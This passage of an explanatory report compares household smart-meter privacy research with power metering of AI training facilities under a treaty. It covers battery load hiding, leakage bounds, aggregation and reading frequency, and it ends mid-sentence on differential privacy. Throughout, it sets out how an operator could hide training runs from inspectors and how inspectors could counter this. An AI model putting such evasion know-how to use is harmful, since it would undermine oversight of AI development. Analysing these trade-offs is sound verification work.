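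These attacks depend on measuring close to a single chip. In Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings of an H200, most of the signal from AI work was below about 20,000 Hz. Their classifier did almost as well with about 39,000 readings a second as with 10 million, but even the lower rate is nearly 2,000 times that of a facility meter taking 20 readings a second.

A facility meter would have trouble detecting a model's layers, as Llama 3 illustrates. The model has 126 layers, according to Chu and colleagues. Meta divided them among 16 stages, each on separate chips, so one chip handled about eight layers. In a 6.2-second iteration, each stage processed 16 sequences of text. If a stage processed them one at a time, it spent roughly 50 milliseconds on each layer of each sequence. A meter would need at least 40 readings a second to detect the change from one layer to the next. Even then, the 16 stages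 would be working on different layers at once, and the meter would record only their combined power.

Some additional checks would require an inspector to measure closer to the chips, which would remove this natural protection for the operator's secrets. For example, Kimpson and colleagues suggest reading a chip's clock speed with an antenna beside the rack. That antenna would be much nearer to the conditions of these attacks than a meter on the input cable.

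### A rival's advantages over a burglar

No published study seems to have recovered a model's size, batch size or structure from the load trace of a real facility. This is the main weakness of the comparison with homes, where researchers inferred showers and films from real meters and could check the results. For facilities, the measurements show that power changes with the work, and the arithmetic shows what someone might infer from those changes. Nobody appears to have tested whether the inferences would be correct when several jobs share a site and the operator keeps the settings secret.

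A rival state would have some advantages over a burglar, though. An AI developer can buy or rent the same chips and run thousands of test jobs on them, whereas a burglar can't easily rebuild a family's kitchen to record its appliances. The inspector may also have a declaration of the number of chips, which leaves one less quantity to estimate. But an approximate answer is often enough for a burglar, who only needs to know that a house is probably empty. An estimate of 300 to 490 billion parameters may add little to what a rival's analysts have already guessed from a model's speed and price.

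The timing and reliability of training runs are probably at greater risk, because inferring them requires neither fast readings nor assumptions about the model. Averaging the readings over several minutes would hide the time per iteration, but not the start and end of a long run.

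## Can a battery hide an AI facility's load as it can a home's?

Averaging the readings protects an operator only if the inspector agrees to it. An operator can also act alone by changing the load the meter measures, usually with a battery. The battery supplies part of the power when demand rises and recharges when demand falls, so the meter no longer shows what the equipment behind it is drawing. Researchers call this load hiding, and nearly all of their work on it concerns homes.

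*Privacy-Aware Smart Metering* (Giaconi, Gündüz and Poor, 2018) distinguishes load hiding from methods that alter the readings before the utility receives them. Altered readings are less useful for running the grid, and a utility can get around them by putting its own sensor on the cable outside the house. Load hiding leaves the readings exact, so a second sensor on the same cable would show the same thing. The distinction matters even more under a treaty, because the operator can't alter the inspector's readings but controls everything behind the meter.

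### Ways to run the battery

The simplest method is to hold the metered load flat by having the battery cancel each change in demand for as long as it can. *Privacy Measures and Storage Technologies for Battery-Based Load Hiding* (Arzamasov, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2020) calls this the best-effort method. Suppose a home is drawing 300 watts when someone switches on a 2,000-watt kettle. The battery supplies the extra 2,000 watts, and the meter still shows 300. Running the kettle for three minutes takes 0.1 kilowatt-hours (kWh), less than 1% of the 13.5 kWh that a Tesla Powerwall 2 holds. But batteries also have a maximum power. The smallest battery in the paper's comparison could deliver only 270 watts, so the meter would still show a step of 1,730 watts.

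A battery also can't keep the metered load flat once it is full or empty, so load levelling changes the target load. When the battery runs low, the target moves to a level that lets the battery recharge, and when the battery is nearly full, the target moves slightly below the home's current demand so that the battery drains.

Stepping methods hold the metered load at whole multiples of the battery's maximum power. With a 1-kilowatt battery and a demand of 2.3 kilowatts, the meter shows either 2 or 3, because the battery either supplies 0.3 kilowatts or absorbs 0.7. Lazy stepping stays on the same step for as long as possible. Lazy charging drains the battery completely before refilling it, which means fewer charging cycles. Random charging leaves the choice to chance, and discharges with a probability equal to the fraction of the battery that is full. (Other methods use the battery to add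 random noise of a calibrated size, as differential privacy requires.)

A home may not need a battery to hide its load. *Privacy vs. NILM* describes work by Egarter, Prokop and Elmenreich that uses an electric water boiler instead. The boiler heats at times that mask smaller appliances such as a coffee machine, and the family still gets its usual amount of hot water.

### How much the readings still leak

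To compare such methods, researchers need a measure of what an outsider can still learn. The most common one is mutual information. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits: a fair coin toss has one bit, and a toss whose result is certain has none. For a demand X that takes each value x with probability p(x), the entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log<sub>2</sub> p(x)

The mutual information I(X; Y) is the entropy of X minus the entropy that remains, on average, once the outsider has seen Y. It is zero only if the two are independent. The leakage rate is the mutual information between the whole series of true demands and the whole series of meter readings, divided by the number of readings T:

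L = I(X<sub>1</sub>, …, X<sub>T</sub>; Y<sub>1</sub>, …, Y<sub>T</sub>) / T

*Smart Meter Privacy with Renewable Energy and an Energy Storage Device* (Giaconi, Gündüz and Poor, 2017) points out that this measure doesn't depend on which NILM program the outsider uses or how powerful their computer is. A low leakage rate therefore also limits what future programs could learn.

*Information-Theoretic Privacy for Smart Metering Systems with a Rechargeable Battery* (Li, Khisti and Mahajan, 2015) derives the lowest leakage rate that any method can achieve. In its simplest case, a home uses either zero or one unit of energy between readings, each with probability ½, and the battery holds one unit. Without the battery, each reading reveals the home's demand exactly, so the leakage rate is 1 bit per reading.

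Buying a unit whenever the battery is empty and nothing whenever it is full still leaves the leakage rate at practically 1 bit. Under this rule, the purchase doesn't depend on what the home is using at that moment. But after each purchase, the battery is empty if the home has just used a unit and full if it hasn't, so the next reading repeats the demand one step late.

A rule that uses chance works better. If the battery is empty and the home needs a unit, the home has to buy one, and if the battery is full and the home needs nothing, it can't buy any. In the other two situations the home can either buy a unit or not, and a coin toss decides. Earlier researchers had calculated numerically that this rule leaks 0.5 bits per reading. Li and colleagues proved that no rule can leak less, even one that uses the entire history.

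Their proof covers any case where each demand is independent of the ones before it. The lowest possible leakage rate is then

J = min [H(S − X) − H(S)]

where S is the battery's charge, independent of the demand X, and the minimum is over all the ways of distributing the charge between empty and full. In the simplest case, the best choice is to have the battery full half the time. S − X is then −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, which has an entropy of 1.5 bits. Subtracting the 1 bit of H(S) leaves 0.5.

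Larger batteries hide demand better. For six identical devices, each on half the time, the demand has an entropy of about 2.33 bits per reading. A battery that can run five of the devices from one reading to the next reduces the leakage rate to 0.46 bits per reading, and one that can run all six reduces it to 0.38.

Real demand is rarely independent, since a heater that is on now will probably be on at the next reading. For such cases, Li and colleagues find the best method by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last reading. They keep track of the outsider's belief π, which is the probability, given all earlier readings, of each combination of current demand and battery charge. At each step the controller chooses a rule a, which sets the chance of each possible purchase for every such combination. The least leakage from time t onwards is

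V<sub>t</sub>(π) = min<sub>a</sub> [I(a; π) + expected V<sub>t+1</sub>(π′)]

The first term is what the next reading will leak, and π′ is the outsider's belief after seeing it. The second term counts later leakage, because a rule that leaks little now could leave the battery in a state that forces it to leak more then. The solution has no simple formula, and in practice a computer can only approximate it.

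### A guarantee for any pattern of demand

All of these results require knowing how demand behaves statistically. Arrieta and Esnaola (2017), in *Smart Meter Privacy via the Trapdoor Channel*, avoid this by adapting a result about a box of coloured balls, where one ball has to leave each time another goes in. They show that, whatever the demand, a suitable method can keep the leakage rate to at most

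1 / ⌊(β + 1) / α⌋

bits per reading. Here β is the battery's capacity and α is the most the home can use between readings, both in whole units of energy, and the brackets mean rounding down. The method divides time into blocks and draws either nothing or the maximum for the whole of each block.

A home with a Powerwall 2, a peak demand of 4.5 kilowatts and a reading every 15 minutes can use at most 1.125 kWh between readings. The battery holds 12 times that, so each block can last three hours. A day has eight blocks with two options each, so its load trace can reveal at most 8 bits. If an outsider already knows that the home uses 11 kWh a day, which is typical of a three-person household in Germany, a tighter version of the bound gives about 3.8 bits. More frequent readings would not change the daily limit, because the length of a block depends only on the battery's capacity and the peak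 demand.

This protection is strong, but few utilities would welcome customers who draw full power for three hours and then nothing. The controller also has to know how much energy the home will use in the coming block before choosing what to draw. That is difficult for a family but would be much easier for an AI facility, where the operator schedules the work. All of these theorems also assume a battery that loses no energy.

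Arrieta and Esnaola also prove that some patterns of demand can't be hidden by any method. If a home uses either nothing or the maximum for periods longer than the battery can cover, an outsider can always tell which it was. A battery can shift energy in time, but two histories that start with the same battery charge and differ in total energy use by more than the battery's capacity can't produce the same readings.

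### Why comparisons of the methods disagree

A householder would like to know which method works best, and the experiments don't provide an answer. Arzamasov and colleagues tested seven versions of the methods above on 37 household load traces with four batteries, and scored the results with 25 privacy measures. That made 25,900 experiments. Almost every method came first by some measures and last by others. These are some of the average rankings, where 1 is the best of the seven and 7 the worst:

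| Measure, applied to changes in load | Best-effort | Lazy charging | Lazy stepping | Load levelling | Random charging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation-based (R<sup>2</sup>) | 2 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Mutual information, two levels of change | 2 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Mutual information, independent readings | 4 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Mutual information, each reading linked to the last | 5 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

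The last three rows are all estimates of mutual information. The true value depends on the probability of every possible load trace, but researchers usually have only one trace per home, so they have to make simplifying assumptions, which can make the estimate badly wrong. For example, the outsider learns almost everything under the rule that repeats each demand one step late. Yet a measure of leakage that ignores the order of the readings would be zero, because demand and purchase are independent when compared one reading at a time.

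Other measures give different results because they assess whether different kinds of information are hidden. Kullback–Leibler divergence compares how often each level of power occurs with and without the battery. It can show whether the battery hides the fact that a family never cooks at home, but not whether it hides what the family did last Tuesday. Under the method that Li and colleagues proved optimal for independent demand, every level occurs exactly as often in the readings as in the true demand, so the method provides no privacy by this measure.

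Many measures also give good scores to readings that merely look different from the true load, even if an outsider could easily reverse the change. Arzamasov and colleagues argue that a sound measure should never score an outsider's reconstruction worse than the raw readings, but they don't propose a full replacement.

The choice of battery also affected the rankings. One version of best-effort came first with the smallest battery and last with the other three. A method that did well in one study could therefore do badly in a household with a different battery.

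Zhang, Sun and Mustafa criticise mutual information for another reason in *Proactive Load-Shaping Strategies with Privacy-Cost Trade-offs in Residential Households*. A kettle runs for only a few minutes a day, so a method can have a low average leakage rate and still expose every use of the kettle. They trained a battery controller to mask real load signatures and create false ones. The controller reduced a NILM program's F1 score by 95% for the kettle and 92% for the toaster. But that program was trained on unmasked load traces, and one trained on masked traces might do considerably better, as Rahman and Tajdari's classifier did once it was trained on examples of a disguise.

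### How much storage would an AI facility need?

The published figures that Kimpson and colleagues based their simulations on suggest a facility that draws 100 megawatts (MW) while its chips compute and about 30 MW less while they communicate. To flatten this training cycle, a store has to hold the metered load at its average. If the swing is ΔP, each cycle lasts T seconds and computing fills a fraction ρ of it, the store discharges at ΔP(1 − ρ) for ρT seconds. It recharges at ΔPρ during the rest of the cycle. The energy going in and out each time is

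E = ΔP × ρ(1 − ρ) × T

With a swing of 30 MW, ρ = 0.65 and one cycle a second, the battery would have to store 30 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 6.8 MJ per cycle, or about 1.9 kWh. One Powerwall could hold seven times as much. But the battery would also have to absorb 19.5 MW during each communication phase, which would take more than 4,200 Powerwalls at 4.6 kW each.

Hiding the daily pattern takes far more storage. Suppose a facility that serves users draws 100 MW for 12 hours and 30 MW for the other 12. Its average is 65 MW, so a battery would have to supply 35 MW for 12 hours, or 420 megawatt-hours (MWh), to keep the load flat. That is more than 200,000 times the energy needed for the one-second cycle, although the power is less than twice as high.

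| What the operator wants to hide | Energy to store | Highest power of the store |
|---|---|---|
| 30 MW cycle lasting 1 second | 1.9 kWh | 19.5 MW |
| The same cycle lasting 6.2 seconds, as estimated for Llama 3 | 12 kWh | 19.5 MW |
| A 30 MW drop during a 33-second checkpoint | 275 kWh | 30 MW |
| 12 hours at 100 MW, then 12 hours at 30 MW | 420 MWh | 35 MW |
| An extra 30 MW of training for 30 days | 21,600 MWh | 30 MW |

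A data centre could easily meet the storage needs in the first three rows. Data centres already have uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), batteries that keep the computers running when the grid fails. A UPS that could supply 100 MW for one minute would hold about 1,700 kWh, nearly 900 times what the one-second cycle needs.

Wear would be a bigger obstacle than size. Arzamasov and colleagues list lifetimes of 3,200 to 10,000 cycles for home lithium batteries, and the training cycle repeats 86,400 times a day. A battery of exactly 1.9 kWh would reach 10,000 full cycles in less than three hours. In the one-minute UPS, each cycle would be very shallow, but the cycles would add up to about 98 full charges a day, or 10,000 in a little over three months. Shallow cycles usually do less damage, so the UPS might last longer. Lead-acid batteries would be worse, at 1,200 to 1,800 cycles. Flow batteries,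 which store energy in tanks of liquid, last around 10,000 cycles but return only 75% to 85% of the energy. Capacitors suit the fast cycle better than any of these because each cycle needs so little energy.

At the 2020 price of a Powerwall, 420 MWh of battery storage would cost about €210 million. By comparison, a 100 MW facility might hold 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, worth about $3 billion at the price implied by Baker and colleagues' replacement-cost estimate. A state with valuable secrets could afford the batteries, but their size would make them hard to hide from anyone visiting the site.

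No plausible battery could hide a month of extra training. Even the 420 MWh store would run out after supplying an extra 30 MW for 14 hours. Arrieta and Esnaola proved this limit for homes, and it applies equally to AI facilities because it depends only on the conservation of energy. The operator would need some other explanation for the extra load, such as an increase in declared inference.

### Operators already smooth the load

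An inspector can't treat smoothing as a sign of cheating, because the grid needs it. In May 2026 NERC issued its highest level of alert about large computing loads. According to Mughees and colleagues, NERC identified AI training and electric arc furnaces as the loads most likely to force oscillations on the grid. Southern Company's 10 MW limit would require an operator with a 30 MW swing to remove two-thirds of it.

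Mughees and colleagues assign capacitors inside the racks to power changes lasting milliseconds to seconds, the UPS to those lasting milliseconds to minutes, and a large battery for the whole site to slower ones. Storage that holds energy E can cover a change in power of ΔP for about E/ΔP, so a small store can't smooth out slower fluctuations. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 racks, which include storage shelves, reduce the peak power drawn from the grid by about 30% compared with older racks doing the same work, though the chips themselves draw the same power as before.

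Chips can also smooth their own load. Mughees and colleagues mention settings that limit how fast a chip's power changes or keep its power above a minimum. This is close to the boiler method for homes, but a boiler stores useful heat, while the energy a chip burns to fill a gap is wasted. Filling a 30 MW gap for 35% of the time would waste 10.5 MW on average, or about 250 MWh a day. A storage system that returned 90% of its energy would lose only about 16 MWh a day on the same cycle.

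Partial smoothing may hide a training load less well than it appears to. Kimpson and colleagues' detector measures each frequency against the rest of its band, so if a battery shrinks all the fluctuations in that band by the same factor, the result doesn't change until the meter's own noise becomes significant. In their simulations, the background fluctuations of a training load had about 1,000 times the spectral power of the meter noise, so a battery would have to reduce their amplitude about thirtyfold to bring the two level. That noise level was illustrative, and at a real site pumps and other unsmoothed equipment would add to it. The detector also caught every simulated run in which the operator raised the low phase of the cycle towards the high one.

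Kimpson and colleagues accept that energy storage large enough to flatten the load entirely would erase any pattern a passive meter could find, though they did not simulate this. Such storage would not slow the training down, but the operator would pay for the power electronics, the wear and the lost energy.

### What leakage rate leaves out

The number of bits leaked has little to do with whether an inspector can detect training, so a treaty could not settle the matter by agreeing on a leakage rate low enough to protect the operator and high enough for the inspector. Whether a facility trained on a given day is a yes-or-no question, and the answer is worth at most one bit. A meter taking 20 readings a second takes 1.7 million a day, so a leakage rate of less than a millionth of a bit per reading could in principle be enough to answer it.

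Li and colleagues also leave the regular, predictable part of a home's demand out of their model because, they say, it doesn't affect privacy. This is reasonable if the pattern is common knowledge, such as families using more power in the evening. At an AI facility, the regular part is the training cycle. An inspector wants to know whether that cycle exists, and the operator may want to keep its length secret. Flattening the load to hide the length also removes the inspector's evidence that the cycle exists.

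The worst-case guarantee from the trapdoor channel is no better a guide. It gives no protection when the store holds less energy than the load can use between readings, which is about 4.2 kWh for a 30 MW swing and a reading every half second. Yet a 1.9 kWh store can completely flatten a regular one-second cycle. The guarantee has to hold for any demand, whereas the operator knows when each swing is coming.

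### Moving the meter

In the household studies, the outsider can measure power only on the grid's side of the battery, but a treaty can allow a meter elsewhere. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing the meter, or a second one, between the energy store and the chips, where the load has not yet been smoothed. The inspector could also meter the store itself. To cancel the training cycle, the store has to charge and discharge at the same frequency, so its power shows the cycle that is missing from the input cable. With meters on both the input and the store, the inspector could add the store's output to the input to recover the original load trace, apart from losses.

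This works well if the store serves a whole building or a row of racks, because both meters can stay well away from the chips. It is harder when the storage is inside each rack, as in NVIDIA's GB300 systems, because the inspector would need a meter in every rack. That costs more and comes closer to the conditions under which researchers have extracted details of a model's structure. If the chips smooth their own load, there is no store to meter and nowhere outside the chip to measure the unsmoothed load.

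On-site generation can also hide load from the meter. Giaconi and colleagues found that a home leaks less information when it has its own source of renewable energy, such as solar panels, because part of its demand never passes through the meter. According to Mughees and colleagues, a growing number of AI data centres are installing gas turbines, fuel cells and other generation on site. A gas turbine can run for as long as it has fuel, so it doesn't share the battery's limit on hiding total energy use.

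In July 2026, after a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia, data centres moved about 3.9 gigawatts of load from the grid to their backup systems. A meter on the grid connection would have shown the load disappear, although the backup could keep the computers running. A treaty meter would therefore have to measure the power from every source on the site, or sit downstream of all of them.

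An operator who accepts a meter between the battery and the facility's load can still use the battery to hide that load from the utility, neighbours and anyone who taps the outside cable. The battery can't hide it from the inspector, who has the unsmoothed readings. Protecting secrets from the inspector requires limiting how detailed those readings are or who can see them.

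## Does adding readings together, or taking them less often, protect an AI facility?

Utilities already limit the detail of their readings by adding together those of many homes or by taking them less often, and both methods cost much less than a large battery. Neither works as well for an AI facility. A sum hides one home among many because each uses power independently, but the chips in a training run all change their power together, so their sum still shows the changes. Less frequent readings hide the training cycle from the inspector as well as a rival, and they still show when a run starts and stops.

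### How a utility can learn only the total

A utility could add up the readings itself, but householders would then have to trust it with their individual figures. Aggregation protocols avoid this by having each meter disguise its reading so that the disguises cancel out in the total. Kursawe, Danezis and Kohlweiss, in *Privacy-friendly Aggregation for the Smart-grid*, propose a version that needs very little from the meters. Each pair of meters first sets up a shared secret key. For each reading, both meters use the key to compute the same random-looking number, which one adds to its reading and the other subtracts.

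Suppose homes A, B and C use 400, 900 and 250 watt-hours (Wh) in 15 minutes. A and B share the number 5,210, A and C share 7,730, and B and C share 1,480. In each pair, the home that comes first in the alphabet adds the number. Results wrap round at 10,000, as a mileage counter does.

| Home | Energy used (Wh) | Mask | Report to the utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | +5,210 + 7,730 = +12,940 | 3,340 |
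| B | 900 | −5,210 + 1,480 = −3,730 | 7,170 |
| C | 250 | −7,730 − 1,480 = −9,210 | 1,040 |

The three reports add up to 11,550, which wraps round to 1,550, the true total. B's report of 7,170 reveals nothing by itself, because any reading could have produced it with a suitable mask. The real protocol wraps round at 2<sup>32</sup>, about 4.3 billion, so a masked reading takes only four bytes. Kursawe and colleagues implemented their protocols on a production meter.

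The masks cancel only if every report arrives. If B's report were lost, the other two would add up to 4,380 instead of 650. Jawurek and colleagues found that some aggregation protocols still work with any number of meters missing, while others fail if even one is missing.

Homomorphic encryption achieves the same result by letting a computer add numbers while they are still encrypted. *Measuring privacy in smart metering anonymized data* (2020) describes schemes in which a neighbourhood's substation obtains only the sum of all the readings.

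Asghar and colleagues call this cryptographic privacy, meaning that nobody learns more than the result of the calculation. Statistical privacy depends on how much the result itself reveals about one household, so adding households to the group can improve it, but better encryption can't.

### How many homes make a safe group?

While Britain was introducing smart meters, the Energy Networks Association, an industry body, concluded that adding together the readings from two homes was enough to protect privacy. Buescher, Boukoros and colleagues (2017), in *Two Is Not Enough*, tested this on several collections of real load traces, the largest from 707 American homes. They gave an attacker two day-long traces from different homes, plus a sum that contained one of them. The attacker tried to work out which one, mainly by checking whether the peaks in each trace also appeared in the sum.

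They scored the attacker's advantage from 0, for someone who does no better than a coin toss, to 1, for someone who is always right. With readings every 15 minutes, the results were:

| Homes in the sum | Attacker's advantage | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 97% |
| 5 | 0.79 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 82% |
| 23 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 65% |
| 92 | 0.20 | 60% |
| 258 | 0.10 | 55% |

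The figures for groups of more than about 100 are less certain because they varied noticeably between simulations. The attacker also had an exact copy of the day's load trace, which a utility would rarely have. However, the attacker knew nothing about the other homes, while a utility would have their past bills. In a harder test, Buescher and colleagues gave the attacker only one load trace and asked whether it was in the sum. The attacker still did clearly better than chance in groups of up to 20.

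An attacker could sometimes detect single appliances in combined readings too. An electric furnace was detectable even when the readings of more than ten homes were added together. An appliance's maximum power was the best predictor of whether it could be detected, so large loads are the hardest to hide in a group.

Some regulators allow for this by limiting the largest customer's share of the total. The California utility regulator's *Decision Adopting Rules to Provide Access to Energy Usage and Usage-Related Data* (CPUC, 2014) requires each published residential total to include at least 100 homes. A total for commercial, agricultural or industrial customers must include at least 15 customers, none accounting for more than 15% of the total. Illinois utilities use a looser rule that requires at least four customers, none accounting for more than 80%, according to Elevate Energy's *Aggregated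 Data Access*.

In its *Open letter on DNOs privacy plans for the access to smart meters* (2016), the British regulator Ofgem requires network companies to process any data covering less than a month until nobody can link it to a household, but it doesn't say how many meters must be combined. National Grid's *Smart Meter Data Privacy Plan* sets the minimum at five meters and doesn't treat the resulting totals as personal data. Smart Data Research UK's *NGED aggregated smart meter usage* (2026) is an open dataset compiled on this basis.

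California's data give one total a month for each group of 100 homes, while National Grid's give one every half hour for each group of five. In the test by Buescher and colleagues, an attacker with 15-minute readings was right 90% of the time for groups of five. A stranger would first need a copy of a family's load trace to pick that family out of the British data, but a minimum of five still looks more like a convention than a measured safe level.

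### Why adding up chips does not hide a training run

Adding up homes works because their loads are largely independent. When one family switches on a kettle, another is probably switching something off, so the changes partly cancel. If N loads each typically fluctuate by σ watts, and any two of them have a correlation of r, their total typically fluctuates by

σ × √(N × [1 + (N − 1) × r])

For independent loads, r is 0 and the total fluctuates by σ√N. For loads that move exactly together, r is 1 and the total fluctuates by σN. Take 10,000 chips that average 600 watts each and fluctuate by 300 watts:

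- Independent chips: 300 W × 100 = 30 kW, or 0.5% of their total power of 6 MW
- Synchronised chips: 300 W × 10,000 = 3 MW, or 50% of the total

Even a correlation of 0.01 between chips would raise the fluctuation from 30 kW to about 300 kW.

The same arithmetic roughly explains the household results. As a group grows, one home's contribution stays the same size while the combined fluctuations of the others grow as √N, so it should become harder to recognise in proportion to √N. Going from 10 homes to 50 should reduce the attacker's advantage by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, which matches the fall from 0.63 to 0.29 in the table. The fit is looser for the larger groups.

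For a training run, adding readings together has the opposite effect. Kimpson and colleagues point out that the combined fluctuations of separate inference systems would grow only as the square root of the number of systems, and the combined oscillations of the chips' power controllers only as the square root of the number of chips. The power swings of the training cycle grow in proportion to the number of chips. In a run on 10,000 chips, they are therefore 100 times larger relative to the controllers' oscillations than they are on a single chip. Other things being equal, large runs should be easier to recognise in a total than small ones.

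A meter on the input cable already measures the total power used by all the chips in the building. Using masks to hide each rack meter's reading and reveal only the sum would give the inspector roughly the same information, so it would add little protection.

Masking could still be useful if the inspector has to meter each rack, for instance because the racks contain storage that smooths the load before it reaches the input cable. The inspector would learn the facility's total unsmoothed load from the masked readings, but not how the work is divided among racks. Kursawe and colleagues also describe protocols that check a masked total against a feeder meter to detect theft or leaks. An inspector could use one to compare the racks' total with the reading at the input cable, after allowing for cooling, conversion losses and the storage itself.

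The rack meters would need much better timing than household meters. If half of them ran half a second late, a one-second training cycle would largely cancel out in the sum. The operator would also have to trust that the inspector's meters sent only masked readings.

### Would adding up facilities work?

The loads of separate facilities are mostly independent, so adding many of them together is closer to adding households together, but finding enough facilities is difficult. California's rule for industry requires a group to have at least 15 members, none of which draws more than 15% of the total. A site drawing 1 gigawatt could therefore belong only to a group that drew at least 6.7 gigawatts, which is more than the 3.9 gigawatts that data centres in Northern Virginia moved to backup power in July 2026. A state might have 15 large AI sites, but the biggest would probably draw more than 15%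 of their total.

Utilities already have this problem with large customers. *CPUC Data Rule Failure for San Mateo County* (2017), from C/CAG, an association of local governments in California, lists which totals met the 15-customer rule. In the first four cities on the list, residential electricity met the rule on its own. Three of the four had industrial customers, whose electricity use had to be added to the commercial total. For two cities, the industrial gas figures still failed and were left out.

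Even a large enough group might not hide a training run. Suppose one of 15 equal facilities is training and the rest are running inference. The training cycle keeps its full size in the sum, while the irregular fluctuations of the other 14 add up to only 3.7 times those of one facility. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a similar case on a single meter, with unrelated work making up half the load, and all three of their more elaborate classifiers still detected the training. Nobody seems to have tested a sum over whole facilities.

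If combining the group's readings hid a training run from a rival, it would hide the run from the inspector too. If the run still showed, the inspector would know that somebody was training but not who. The problem is worse if the treaty allows some sites to train. Three licensed runs would normally produce three lines in the spectrum, and a fourth line would suggest a violation without showing where it was. The extra line could also come from a licensed site that had split its work into two runs. Kimpson and colleagues say that even at one facility, matching a line to a run would require information that their detector doesn't use.

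To find the violator, the inspector would have to look at smaller groups and eventually at single facilities. Overlapping sums can also reveal a single facility's load by accident. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned the California regulator that someone could compare the answers to several overlapping requests. If a group of facilities draws 1,500 megawatts and then 1,400 after one closes for maintenance, anyone who knows which one closed can work out that it drew 100 megawatts. Adding noise to the sums would make such subtraction less exact.

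Sums are more suitable when the rule applies to a total. If a treaty limited the total power that a state's declared AI facilities could draw, the inspector would need only the masked total from their meters. Such a rule would limit computing only loosely, because the energy used per operation varies widely.

### What slower readings hide in a home

Taking readings less often fairly quickly hides the details of what people are doing. Jawurek and colleagues describe an experiment that used electrical noise from televisions, at frequencies of up to 250,000 Hz, to identify films from a collection of 1,200. Accuracy reached 92% for some sets. In another experiment, researchers took 1,000 readings a second from a computer and could correctly identify, about 60% of the time, which of eight websites it was loading. Readings every two seconds were still enough to identify films on some televisions,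 but a 15-minute average would remove the changes in brightness that made this possible.

Routines are harder to hide. Jawurek and colleagues studied anonymous load traces from 53 homes over 221 days and found that a program could tell the homes apart by their patterns of use. They concluded that only very infrequent readings or frequent changes of pseudonym would prevent this. In experiments by Buescher and colleagues, an attacker still had an advantage of about 0.5 when the readings of two homes were added together and taken only every four hours. For groups of ten or more homes, the interval between readings made little difference.

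### What slower readings would hide at an AI facility

An AI facility's power use also has fast details and slow routines. The next table shows what would probably remain visible if the operator didn't smooth the load. The checkpoint figures assume that power drops by 30 MW during a 33-second pause, and that the whole pause falls within one reading when the interval is long enough to contain it.

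| Readings | Start and end of a run | Failures and checkpoints | Training cycle | Chip-level detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute averages | Visible | Long stops visible; the checkpoint lowers one reading by 1.1 MW | Lost | Lost |
| 1-minute averages | Visible | Mostly visible; the checkpoint lowers one reading by 16.5 MW | Lost | Lost |
| 1-second averages | Visible | Visible | Lost at one second per cycle; visible if much slower | Lost |
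| 2 to 20 a second, each averaged over at most half a second | Visible | Visible | Visible | Lost |
| 30 to 60 a second, from a phasor measurement unit | Visible | Visible | Visible | Mostly lost |
| 1,200 or more a second, from a waveform recorder | Visible | Visible | Visible | Uncertain; power supplies smooth out much of it |

*Applicability and Limitation Analysis of PMU Data and Phasor Concept* (Ou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of an oscillation survives when a phasor measurement unit converts the electrical waveform into readings. At 2.5 Hz, a unit that analyses one mains cycle at a time preserves 99.7% of the oscillation, and one that analyses five cycles preserves 93%. At 20 Hz, the one-cycle unit still preserves 80%, but a three-cycle unit preserves none, because three mains cycles last exactly as long as one full oscillation.

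That loss at 20 Hz could help the operator. In the Llama 3 example, the chips moved from one layer of the model to the next about 20 times a second, so a phasor measurement unit might remove much of whatever trace the layers left in the facility's load. A waveform recorder would preserve that trace, although the layers running on different chips would still overlap.

A one-second average hides the training cycle in some runs but not others. It removes a smooth one-second cycle but leaves 96% of the swing in a 6.2-second cycle, the length estimated for Llama 3. Hiding that longer cycle would take an average over about 6.2 seconds, or over a much longer period such as a minute, which would leave at most 3% of the swing. An operator who wanted protection for every plausible run would therefore need much less frequent readings than one a second.

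### The inspector and the rival look for the same cycle

An inspector who detects the training cycle also learns the time per iteration, which is one divided by the cycle's frequency. Averaging readings over a window long enough to remove the cycle hides the iteration time from a rival, but it also removes the sign of training that Kimpson and colleagues' tracker needs. A window short enough to preserve that sign also reveals the iteration time.

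Aliasing partly avoids this problem. At two unfiltered readings a second, the tracker still detects a 1.3 Hz cycle, but at 0.7 Hz. The inspector can't easily tell whether each iteration takes 1.43 seconds or 0.77. A rival calculating the product of model size and batch size would therefore get two possible answers that differ by a factor of 1.9.

This gains the operator little, since other information might rule out one of the answers. The inspector would also have to give up the margin that comes with 10 or 20 readings a second. An even slower meter would leave more possible answers, but the tracker missed most training at one reading a second. At that rate it searched only the part of its range below 0.5 Hz, so a detector designed for aliased cycles might do better.

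Taking readings less often also does little to protect the secrets that are easiest to read from a load trace. Even a 15-minute average would show many failures. If power dropped by 30 MW for three minutes, the average would fall by 6 MW. Readings would have to be monthly or less frequent to hide the dates of Meta's 54-day training run, which would leave the inspector with little more than an energy total.

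An inspector with 15-minute readings could still tell a steady load from the daily pattern typical of inference. But some inference also runs day and night, and an operator could schedule other work to imitate a daily pattern. So these readings could give an inspector a reason to ask questions, but they would be poor proof of training.

The operator's utility may also collect much finer readings than a treaty would allow the inspector. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a rule on Long Island, New York, that limits large customers' power swings between 5 and 55 Hz and requires at least 600 waveform readings a second to check compliance. Averaging the treaty readings would hide those details from the inspector, but not from a spy with access to the utility's records.

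Continuous waveform readings produce more data than most utilities' networks can carry. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest analysing the readings on a computer at the site and sending only a summary to the utility. Under a treaty, the same arrangement would let the meter take fast readings without the inspector receiving them, provided both sides trusted the computer.

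## Does differential privacy work when only one facility is watched?

Summing and averaging meter readings remove detail but don't guarantee privacy, because anyone who knows the other readings in a sum can subtract them to find the remaining one. Differential privacy adds random noise to the published figure, which limits what anyone can learn about one home, however much they know about the others. In a large group, the noise is small relative to the total, so the utility loses little accuracy. A treaty meter measures a single facility, so the total is that facility's own power use, and noise large enough to hide it would make the reading much less accurate.

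### How the guarantee works

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one protected item. In metering the item is usually a household, so a street's readings and the same readings with one family's data changed are neighbours. A procedure A that publishes noisy results is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbours D<sub>1</sub> and D<sub>2</sub> and every set S of possible results,

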